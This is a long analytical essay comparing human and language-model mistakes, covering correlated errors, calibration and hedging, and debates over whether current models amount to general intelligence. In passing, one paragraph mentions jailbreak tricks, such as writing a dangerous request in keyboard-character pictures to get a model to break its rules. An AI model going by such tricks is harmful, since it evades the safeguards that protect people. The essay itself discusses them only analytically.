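People and models were least accurate on different kinds of task in the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues. People scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and highest on visual ones (84%), while the models' accuracy ranged from 98% on the mathematical tasks down to 83% on the visual ones. Part of this reversal may come from the rule that at least one model had to get each question wrong. Because models are good at logic, a logic puzzle would have to be harder than a counting task to meet this rule, and more people would then get it wrong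 too.

People's expectations of difficulty help somewhat in predicting a model's errors within one kind of task, but they are a poor guide from one kind to another. Models, like people, find long additions harder than short ones, but a model that solves a hard logic puzzle may still be unable to count the keys in a photograph. Human and model difficulties also seem to match poorly in marking schoolwork. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines results on short-answer marking, found no reliable link between the questions human markers disagree on and the questions models mark badly.

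Making a problem easier for people can even make it harder for a model. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers rewrote well-known puzzles to make the solutions trivial. Reasoning models of the time did well on the originals but tended to fail on the trivial versions, much as they did with the altered surgeon riddle. Current models still fail this way occasionally. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of wrong answers to models solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise.

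Models are also poor at estimating what people find hard. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how difficult questions were for students correlated at only 0.34 with the actual difficulty, and GPT-4.1's at 0.44. The models' estimates resembled each other but did not match what students found hard. Yet *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human difficulty can be read from models' internal activity on mathematics problems, even when it no longer predicts the model's own mistakes. If both results hold for the same models, those models contain information about human difficulty that they do not use when asked to estimate it.

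### What people conclude from one answer

A user cannot test a model on every question, so she tests it on a few and guesses how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate.

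For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did revise their estimates, their revisions were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Someone who saw a model fail a chemistry question, for example, would probably lower her estimate for a question about metabolism. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones did, and a failure on an easy question made people doubt that the model could answer harder ones.

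These inferences were often wrong. For example, Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after several players on a football team swapped places. People then became more confident that it could work out Alice's position in a nearly identical puzzle, but it could not.

Such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will also trust it with single-variable ones, and may end up with more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

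The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations matched eight real models. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers were penalised so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, but the differences were tiny, with scores ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best of the smaller models. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how sceptical people were about the questions that a model got wrong. People trust a model more when it is usually right, as they would a good doctor, so the few errors of either will tend to surprise them, even if the model's errors are as orderly as a person's.

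A smaller experiment by the same researchers compares people and models more directly. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing which came from people and which from models. Their predictions were more accurate when the answers came from people. This result is suggestive at most, because only 15 people supplied the human answers and the models are now old, but it fits the reversal that Kelly and colleagues found. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers, like other users, can see a model answer like a person on one task and wrongly expect it to do so on related ones.

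### The same wrong answer from different models

People often deal with unreliable advice by asking someone else. This works only if the second adviser makes different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the checkers are identical, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so two of them add nothing. If they behave identically on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

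*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 open models' answers to about 12,000. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the set of 349, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

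Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This may be because developers train on much the same text with much the same methods. Strong models may also make their remaining mistakes on questions with an especially plausible wrong option or a wrong answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, so they can explain only a little of the overall agreement.

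Majority voting works poorly when models agree on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, a majority of them would be wrong less than 2% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

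Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. They then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not account for the whole 20%.

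Newer models do not all fail in the same ways. On the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues devised, the models with the most similar failures were weaker open ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model and had the most unusual pattern of failures, contrary to the trend that Kim and colleagues found. However, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) found that with reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both broke fewer of the rules in their instructions but distorted slightly more facts. The paper takes this as a sign of a fundamental limitation, but two models that probably had similar training are weak evidence for that.

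Human errors are correlated too. Most of the Grenoble pupils calculated the captain's age, most people turn over the same unhelpful card in Wason's task, and dozens of physicists copied the same misprinted page number. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. Shared schooling and culture affect people much as shared training text affects models.

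None of these studies measured how often two people who both miss a question choose the same wrong option, so they give no human figure to compare with the 60%. The nearest comparison comes from creative tasks, where Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found in 2025 that different models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did. Errors probably follow a similar pattern, but creative answers are only indirect evidence of that. Whatever the human figure is, there is a practical difference, because millions of users can consult the same model and no single person gives advice on that scale.

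### Whether mistakes cluster and come with doubt

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that model errors are of a different kind because they are so hard to anticipate. They write that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They write that models err at seemingly random times and on any topic, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Models are also as confident when wrong as when right, according to Schneier and Sanders.

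Language models make more errors on some topics than on others, though not always on the topics a person would guess. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested erred more on harder questions, and those that Kelly and colleagues tested erred mostly on images.

Schneier and Sanders's claim has stronger support when the questions are closely related. A model that lacked the skill shared by Kelly and colleagues' four versions of a question should have failed several of them, but failing one version only weakly predicted failing another, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. A student who can do calculus might solve three versions of a problem every time and slip on the fourth, though a student who can't do calculus usually wouldn't show that pattern. No people took the other versions of Kelly and colleagues' questions, so the comparison with humans rests on common sense.

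Different models tend to share these isolated failures. In the groups of four questions on which at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for 61% of the wrong attempts, compared with the 43% expected if each model had its own weak spot. The failures are therefore not random, but people cannot easily see their causes.

The claim about confidence does not hold in general either. Several models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy well on the life-expectancy questions, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* shows that a model's internal activity before it writes anything partly predicts whether it will succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on multi-step tasks, but finds that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

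How often models express doubt when they are wrong varies considerably by developer. In the test of easy questions, Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so it is unknown whether the hedging was a useful warning of error. *Relay-Bench* (2026) likewise found large differences in how often GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 guessed when they could not solve a problem. However, a missing answer does not always indicate doubt, since Claude Opus 4.7 stopped on every problem that contained encoded text, apparently because of a safety filter.

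Models still sometimes go ahead when they should stop. *TrustDABench* (2026) tested models with questions about data tables that did not contain the answer. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, failed to give a valid refusal about two-thirds of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about nine times in ten. Schneier and Sanders's description is accurate here, at least for models from the first half of 2026.

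Schneier and Sanders also make human errors look more orderly than they are. People confidently remember words they never saw, defend choices they never made, and claim to know financial terms that do not exist. Schneier and Sanders do mention several similarities between human and model errors, including the effect of wording on opinion polls. They add that some tricks for getting models to break their rules resemble those con artists use on people. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not fool a person.

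One remedy, which a person would not tolerate, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This should work well for the isolated failures that Kelly and colleagues found, because the model usually answers the other versions correctly. It will not help when a model makes the same mistake in every wording, and adding other models will help less if they make it too.

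### Seven proposed divides

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in information to reaching a verdict, and claim that models do something fundamentally different at each.

| Divide | People, on this view | Models, on this view | Main basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and social cues | Start from text | Architecture, some tests of sarcasm |
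| Parsing | Perceive a situation | Cut text into tokens | Architecture |
| Experience | Draw on lived memories and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draw on associations between words | Architecture, some tests of physics and beliefs |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Only calculate | Architecture |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations | Tests with unfamiliar causal relationships |
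| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always answer | Architecture |
| Value | Express values and bear the consequences | Predict words | Architecture |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly infer what models cannot do from how they work. Because a model picks each word from a probability distribution, they describe its output as a random walk through a network of words, and they hold that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. The random walk is a fair description of the output, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. One could also describe a person's typing as a sequence of words with certain probabilities, without learning whether she was thinking. Finding out what happens inside the model takes experiments, and some of these have contradicted their claim.

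Metacognition is the clearest case of models and people differing in degree rather than in kind. The familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found and Gemini 4's refusals both count against the claim that models cannot withhold judgment. A model must always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know." Results on unanswerable questions show that models often use these signals badly, as people do with their own sense of what they know.

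Measurements also support the claim that models handle causes differently from people, since some models did much worse on causal relationships that were not in their training data. Newer results weaken this claim. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about as many moves as a person, which required it to find out what its actions did rather than only repeat familiar associations. This doesn't prove that the model represents causes as people do.

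Current systems have narrowed the gap in grounding, because many now accept images, sound and video. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this access derivative, since the model receives a processed version of a scene and does not explore it with a body. The number of remaining errors on easy questions that are visual supports their point. Search gives a model a source outside its training text, which it can use to correct itself. They argue that such tools make a model more convincing without giving it any understanding. But looking something up can also make an answer more accurate, as it does when a person checks a birthday in a diary.

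Quattrociocchi and colleagues' comparison at the parsing stage seems unfair because it sets the first step of a model's processing, in which a word like "therapist" might be split into misleading tokens, against the finished product of human perception. The human equivalent of tokens would be something like the pattern of light on the retina, which does not contain objects or intentions either. Later layers combine the tokens and can produce internal representations, such as Claude's representation of Texas. Tokens do cause some errors, such as miscounted letters.

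The role of experience is harder to assess. An assistant that saves notes can use this record of earlier events in a later conversation, but nobody has shown that doing so resembles remembering them. Language models make errors on tests of intuitive physics and of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but those tests measure performance and cannot establish that the errors come from lacking a lived past.

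Experiments have examined motivation and value less than the other divides. Reinforcement learning makes models pursue tasks persistently, and whether that amounts to having a goal depends largely on how one defines a goal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a model whose answers ruled out harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing her for the same purpose. These judgments are bizarre together, but their inconsistency doesn't show that the model has no values. The paper's argument that models face no consequences for their errors is stronger. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* paid a fine, while the model that invented the cases faced no penalty. That difference reflects how courts and companies assign responsibility as much as how models work, and it would remain even if a model never made a mistake.

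## Whether these comparisons show how far AI is from general intelligence

Critics often take a model's odd mistakes as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still far away. AGI roughly means AI with broad, flexible competence at about the human level, though researchers dispute the definition. Defenders of current models reply that people make many mistakes too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

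### The argument that people err too

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a version of this reply at a press briefing in May 2025. Asked about hallucination, he said that it depends on how one measures it, but that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways" (BusinessGhana, *AI models hallucinate less than humans*). He argued that hallucination would not keep Anthropic from reaching AGI. He had earlier written that AGI could arrive as early as 2026 (Gülen, 2025, *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*). At another event, he said that people often state falsehoods confidently and, according to Business Today (2025), cited internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes.

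Factual quizzes are a poor test of this claim. A model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so it should answer more questions correctly, but it may still make up answers more often when it lacks the right one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, yet on the questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than declining to answer. Amodei is right that the result depends on the measure. As with citations, nobody has yet measured people and models in the same way.

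Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. The four are professors at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and data science. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, since few people know everything even about their own subject. It also does not require mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working, or abilities beyond those of people. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and a person can't, but nobody counts this against human intelligence.

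They treat hallucination in the same way. People have false memories and biased judgment and still make important contributions, so human error does not rule out intelligence, and Chen and colleagues argue that it should not rule it out in machines either. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. People remember things that never happened, invent reasons for their choices and fail simple puzzles.
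3. Therefore, something can make errors like these and still have general intelligence.
4. The errors that models make are like these.
5. Therefore, their errors do not show that models lack general intelligence.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that models' errors are like people's. It holds fairly well for syllogisms and made-up explanations, but less well for invented court cases or for a model that always solves three versions of an easy question and always fails the fourth. Amodei's remark about "more surprising ways" is relevant because an error is surprising largely when people seldom make it, and such an error can't be excused by pointing to similar human ones.

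How much an error should count against a system depends on how often systems with and without general intelligence make it. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the error = odds before × P(error, if generally intelligent) / P(error, if not)

If generally intelligent systems and other systems make an error equally often, the error is uninformative. If 2% of generally intelligent systems would make it and 40% of other systems would, then seeing a system make it reduces the odds that the system is generally intelligent to a twentieth of what they were. But the only undisputed examples of general intelligence are people, so nobody knows how often a generally intelligent machine would make such an error. If Chen and colleagues are right that intelligence need not work as it does in people, a generally intelligent machine might also make different errors. An error that would be alarming in a person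 is therefore weaker evidence against general intelligence in a model, though it is hard to say how much weaker.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that these errors do not rule out general intelligence. Good doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients, so a misdiagnosis does not prove that a doctor is bad, but it does not prove that she is good either. Similarly, the errors are not proof that language models have general intelligence, since systems without it, such as broken calculators, also give wrong answers.

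Chen and colleagues also offer separate evidence that models are intelligent, arranged in three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by conversing with both in text. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the expert tier, and Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." That conclusion depends on this evidence, and the comparison with human error only answers one objection to it.

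### The case against human intelligence

Scott Alexander's 2025 satire *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, directs the usual objections to AI at people. God promotes human beings on a podcast, and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, is unimpressed. Iblis admits that humans can give correct answers to mathematics problems in controlled situations, but denies that they understand mathematics. One human can solve a type of problem he learned at school, but not a new problem that needs the same method. Another thinks that a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of something lighter. A woman with a doctorate can't draw an accurate map of Europe from memory. Iblis concludes that humans are "obligate bullshitters" and that making chimpanzee brains bigger has failed.

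God's replies parody the excuses of AI companies. The human had no scratchpad, or misread the question, or was an obsolete version.

Iblis concludes from people's failures on simple tests that their successes involve no understanding, and some critics of AI reason the same way about models. His conclusion about people is false, so this way of reasoning must be unsound. The failures he cites also come from many different people, just as lists of AI blunders often draw on many models, none of which makes all the mistakes.

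But the joke depends on readers already knowing that people are intelligent. They know this from their own experience and from everything else people have done, and they have no comparable knowledge about models. An equally unfair critic could attack a talking parrot in a similar dialogue, and the parrot would still not understand its sentences.

### Similar answers from different processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and a longer one in Marcus's newsletter. The longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues confuse good approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. Very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could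 then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody infers from this that pigeons reason abstractly.

This warning is fair, because equal scores can hide different methods, as they did when Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. But the objection holds only if a process unlike the human one cannot produce general intelligence, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not establish that. People doubt that pigeons reason abstractly because pigeons fail at so many other tasks that require it, which is evidence about behaviour rather than process. Testing a model on a wider range of tasks is therefore the natural way to find out whether it has the same limitation.

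Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw their main evidence of a different process from a comparison of how people and models judge news sources. They write that people often withheld firm judgment when the evidence was thin, while models confidently classified the same sources. The published comparison did not measure people's or models' confidence, so it gives this claim little support. It does show that the model and the people valued different things in a news site, but two editors can differ in this way without either lacking judgment.

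Another reply in *Nature*, from April 2026, also concerns process, and Vannacci explains it in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. Vannacci argues that we credit other people with intelligence because we have no better explanation of what they do, but that we have one for language models, since engineers built them and know that they work by predicting the next token. To credit a model with anything more, one would have to show that its behaviour goes beyond this mechanism.

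Knowing what a system learned to do is different from knowing how it does it. Natural selection produced the human brain by favouring ancestors who left more offspring, but that does not explain how someone solves a crossword. Similarly, no one could have deduced from next-word prediction that Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Researchers had to look inside the model. Vannacci would call this complexity rather than mystery. But if a complete account of the mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete account of the brain would mean that humans are not intelligent.

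### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that AGI has always meant robust competence in new situations and current systems lack it. They write that models remain brittle and sensitive to how a prompt is framed, lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They think the high scores partly reflect training on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material. They add that the Turing test is particularly easy to game. Years before language models, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by using conversational tricks on gullible judges.

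It makes sense to test AI on new problems, because a system that has only memorised answers will fail them. But people often fail new problems too. Most of the students who read the story of the general and the fortress did not think of using his plan on the tumour a few minutes later. So the standard has to be something like doing as well as people do when the problem is equally new to both, rather than success on every new problem.

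The evidence from one such test, the ARC-AGI-3 games, has changed since they wrote. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This worry is reasonable for its near-perfect score with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, but less so for its lower score with the standard harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not claim that Astra is AGI.

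Results are lower on longer and messier work. AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores fit the critics' complaint about long tasks better than the game results do, but the size of the shortfall is unclear without human scores on the same tasks.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of medical benchmarks, in which models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes. This is better evidence than a list of blunders. A wrong answer may have many causes, but when a model answers correctly without the relevant information, it shows that the test was not measuring what it was meant to measure. This directly weakens the case for intelligence, because some of the successes it depends on no longer count as evidence.

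Their economic evidence is harder to interpret. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces with its workers and equipment, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They find such a small effect hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues would answer that profitability may result from general intelligence but isn't part of its definition. Slow adoption could also explain small effects, since firms have to reorganise their work before a new tool changes much. We therefore can't tell from weak economic results whether the models lack ability or firms have yet to use it.

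### Whether AGI should copy human faults

Marcus has a separate objection that does not depend on how human and machine errors compare. In his note on hallucination, he argues that nobody trying to build AGI wants to recreate people, with their lies and psychiatric disorders, and that the aim should be machines that can reliably reason and plan about a wide range of matters. Human mistakes do not fix the faults of current models, so he advises anyone hoping for AGI not to take comfort in the resemblance.

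This is right as advice to engineers. The fact that witnesses misremember car crashes doesn't help a judge who receives an invented precedent. But Marcus describes what developers should try to build, while Chen and colleagues ask what general intelligence requires, and one can agree with both. If general intelligence required more reliability than people have, no person would qualify, and AGI would no longer mean human-level intelligence.

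Marcus's own test allows a system to fail some tasks entirely. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and AGI Society notes that they would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, as the AGI Society points out, and many people who argue about it use different definitions. George Musser examines this confusion in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separating how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says the first large language models were the opposite, general but not very capable. He thinks AGI arrived with them, because mastering language let them attempt an open-ended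 range of tasks. By this definition, a hallucination shows that a system performs badly, but not that it lacks generality.

Chen and colleagues use a more demanding definition, which requires breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. Under this definition, errors count against a system only if they make its performance in a whole subject poor by the standard of what individual people can do.

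Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from much less text than people read, let alone the whole internet. A model that never made a mistake could still fail this test because it had learned from too much text.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer the older definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, under which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter also gave it a mathematical form:

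intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. Nobody can calculate the total, because there is no general method for finding K.

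This formula supports the critics less than they suggest. It sets no threshold for general intelligence, and an odd failure lowers an agent's score by at most the weight of the environment in which it occurs. The score also depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues are appealing to a definition based on behaviour while objecting to behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Their complaint about reliability still holds, because a brittle system would lose reward in many slightly different environments and so score worse than a robust one.

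The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of mental test data. Each ability counts for 10% of the total. The table shows the points, out of ten, that two OpenAI models earned.

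| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hallucination is scored under long-term memory retrieval and is worth four of the 100 points. Both models scored zero on it because they frequently hallucinated. One sample question asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign. The correct answer is that he never fought there. The question has a false premise, like the one about Moses and the ark, which people also fall for.

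GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and eliminating hallucination would have raised that to 61. Its largest single loss was the ten points for storing new long-term memories, such as what was said in yesterday's conversation. By this measure, the errors that attract the most attention are a small part of what separated GPT-5 from AGI. Brittleness has no points of its own, so it lowers the score only if an assessor happens to try several versions of a question.

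These are still the latest official scores, because the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scheme's results lists no later model. The 57% therefore describes a system from 2025, not current ones. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better when it works inside a harness, especially on memory. Whether saved notes should count as memory is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to measure underlying abilities, because a system may solve a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. The hallucination score may also be out of date, given how often Gemini 4 now declines to answer when it lacks the answer.

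The choice of an average matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that it lets a system's strengths conceal severe weaknesses. A person with excellent mathematics and no ability to form new memories would need constant care. The paper replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, expressed as fractions of the maximum,

M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

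When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. Lower values of p give more weight to the worst scores. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49%, and as p approaches 0 its score falls to zero, because one of its ten abilities is at zero. Combining the results over a range of p values gives about 24%. The same ten scores therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on how one averages them.

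The top of the scale may also be too high. Sample questions on general knowledge cover the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of well-educated adults would miss both. If few individuals could score 100%, the scheme sets a higher standard than its own definition does, much as critics do when they compare models with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes.

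Definitions based on work lead to different answers again. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). She thinks no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she does not accept that it is AGI.

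A philosopher's blog post on Chen and colleagues' article, *Turing cycles*, similarly concludes that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. This seems the most sensible view. Depending on the definition of general intelligence, the same hallucination can be irrelevant, worth four points in a hundred, or a serious failure of robustness. Further comparisons of human and machine errors will not settle which definition to use.

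### Whether remaining errors predict how far there is to go

The forecasting record of the past two years gives little support for using models' errors as even a rough guide to how far AI is from general intelligence. Using them this way relies on the expectation, which seems reasonable, that harder things are a long way off if models keep failing at things a child can do.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

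Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but they were still too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early.

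The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to AGI Society, OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the proof. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this kind of progress. Marcus had called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

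Not all of these forecasters based their estimates on models' mistakes, so the record is only indirect evidence about errors. Two other cases are more direct. Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster, recalls in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he had doubted whether language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He has changed his mind. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI forecasters had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville adds that models now understand that probabilities sum to 100% and can count the letters in "strawberry".

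The other case is ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the strongest models of spring 2026. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, although the earlier scores had made the remaining distance look enormous. Part of the earlier failure came from settings that made models lose their own reasoning between moves, a kind of problem that developers can sometimes fix quickly. One cannot tell from a score near zero whether the obstacle is of this kind or much harder to remove.

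Trivial failures are also a poor guide to how far AI is from general intelligence, because people have found them in every generation of models. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that Astra had begun the AGI era, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but he would probably have been right about GPT-4 in 2023 too, when models were far less capable.

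Errors that persist while other abilities improve may be a better guide to what is hard for AI than the mere existence of errors. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for new reasoning problems rose from zero to seven, while the scores for hallucination and long-term memory stayed at zero. But the hallucination rate of Google's best models then fell steeply within about a year, so two scores of zero were not enough to predict that hallucination would persist.

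The record does not show that AGI is near, either. Todd's comparison relies mostly on benchmarks and revenue, which developers work hard to improve. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and this part of the record best fits the critics' view. People who underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months may also err in the other direction about the next 18.

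### What a proof and a slip are evidence of

An AI system can solve mathematical problems that people failed to solve for generations and still miscount the keys in a photograph. This seems contradictory only because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can't count a bunch of keys is unlikely to prove a theorem, so we treat performance on one task as evidence of ability at the other. Models' abilities don't go together in the same way, so their performance on one task is weaker evidence of their ability at others.

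The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence that a model can carry out long, original mathematical reasoning. Nobody knew the answer, so the model can't have recited it, and a lucky guess would not pass formal verification. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before this result, attributed earlier successes on open problems to fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. That may describe some of the new results as well, but human mathematicians also build proofs out of known techniques, and a correct proof built that way is no less of an achievement. The proof is not evidence of breadth, though, or even evidence about Astra, because, as AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found it and Astra only helped to verify it. Successes from several systems don't show that any one system could achieve them all, just as Iblis's list of failures did not describe any one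 person.

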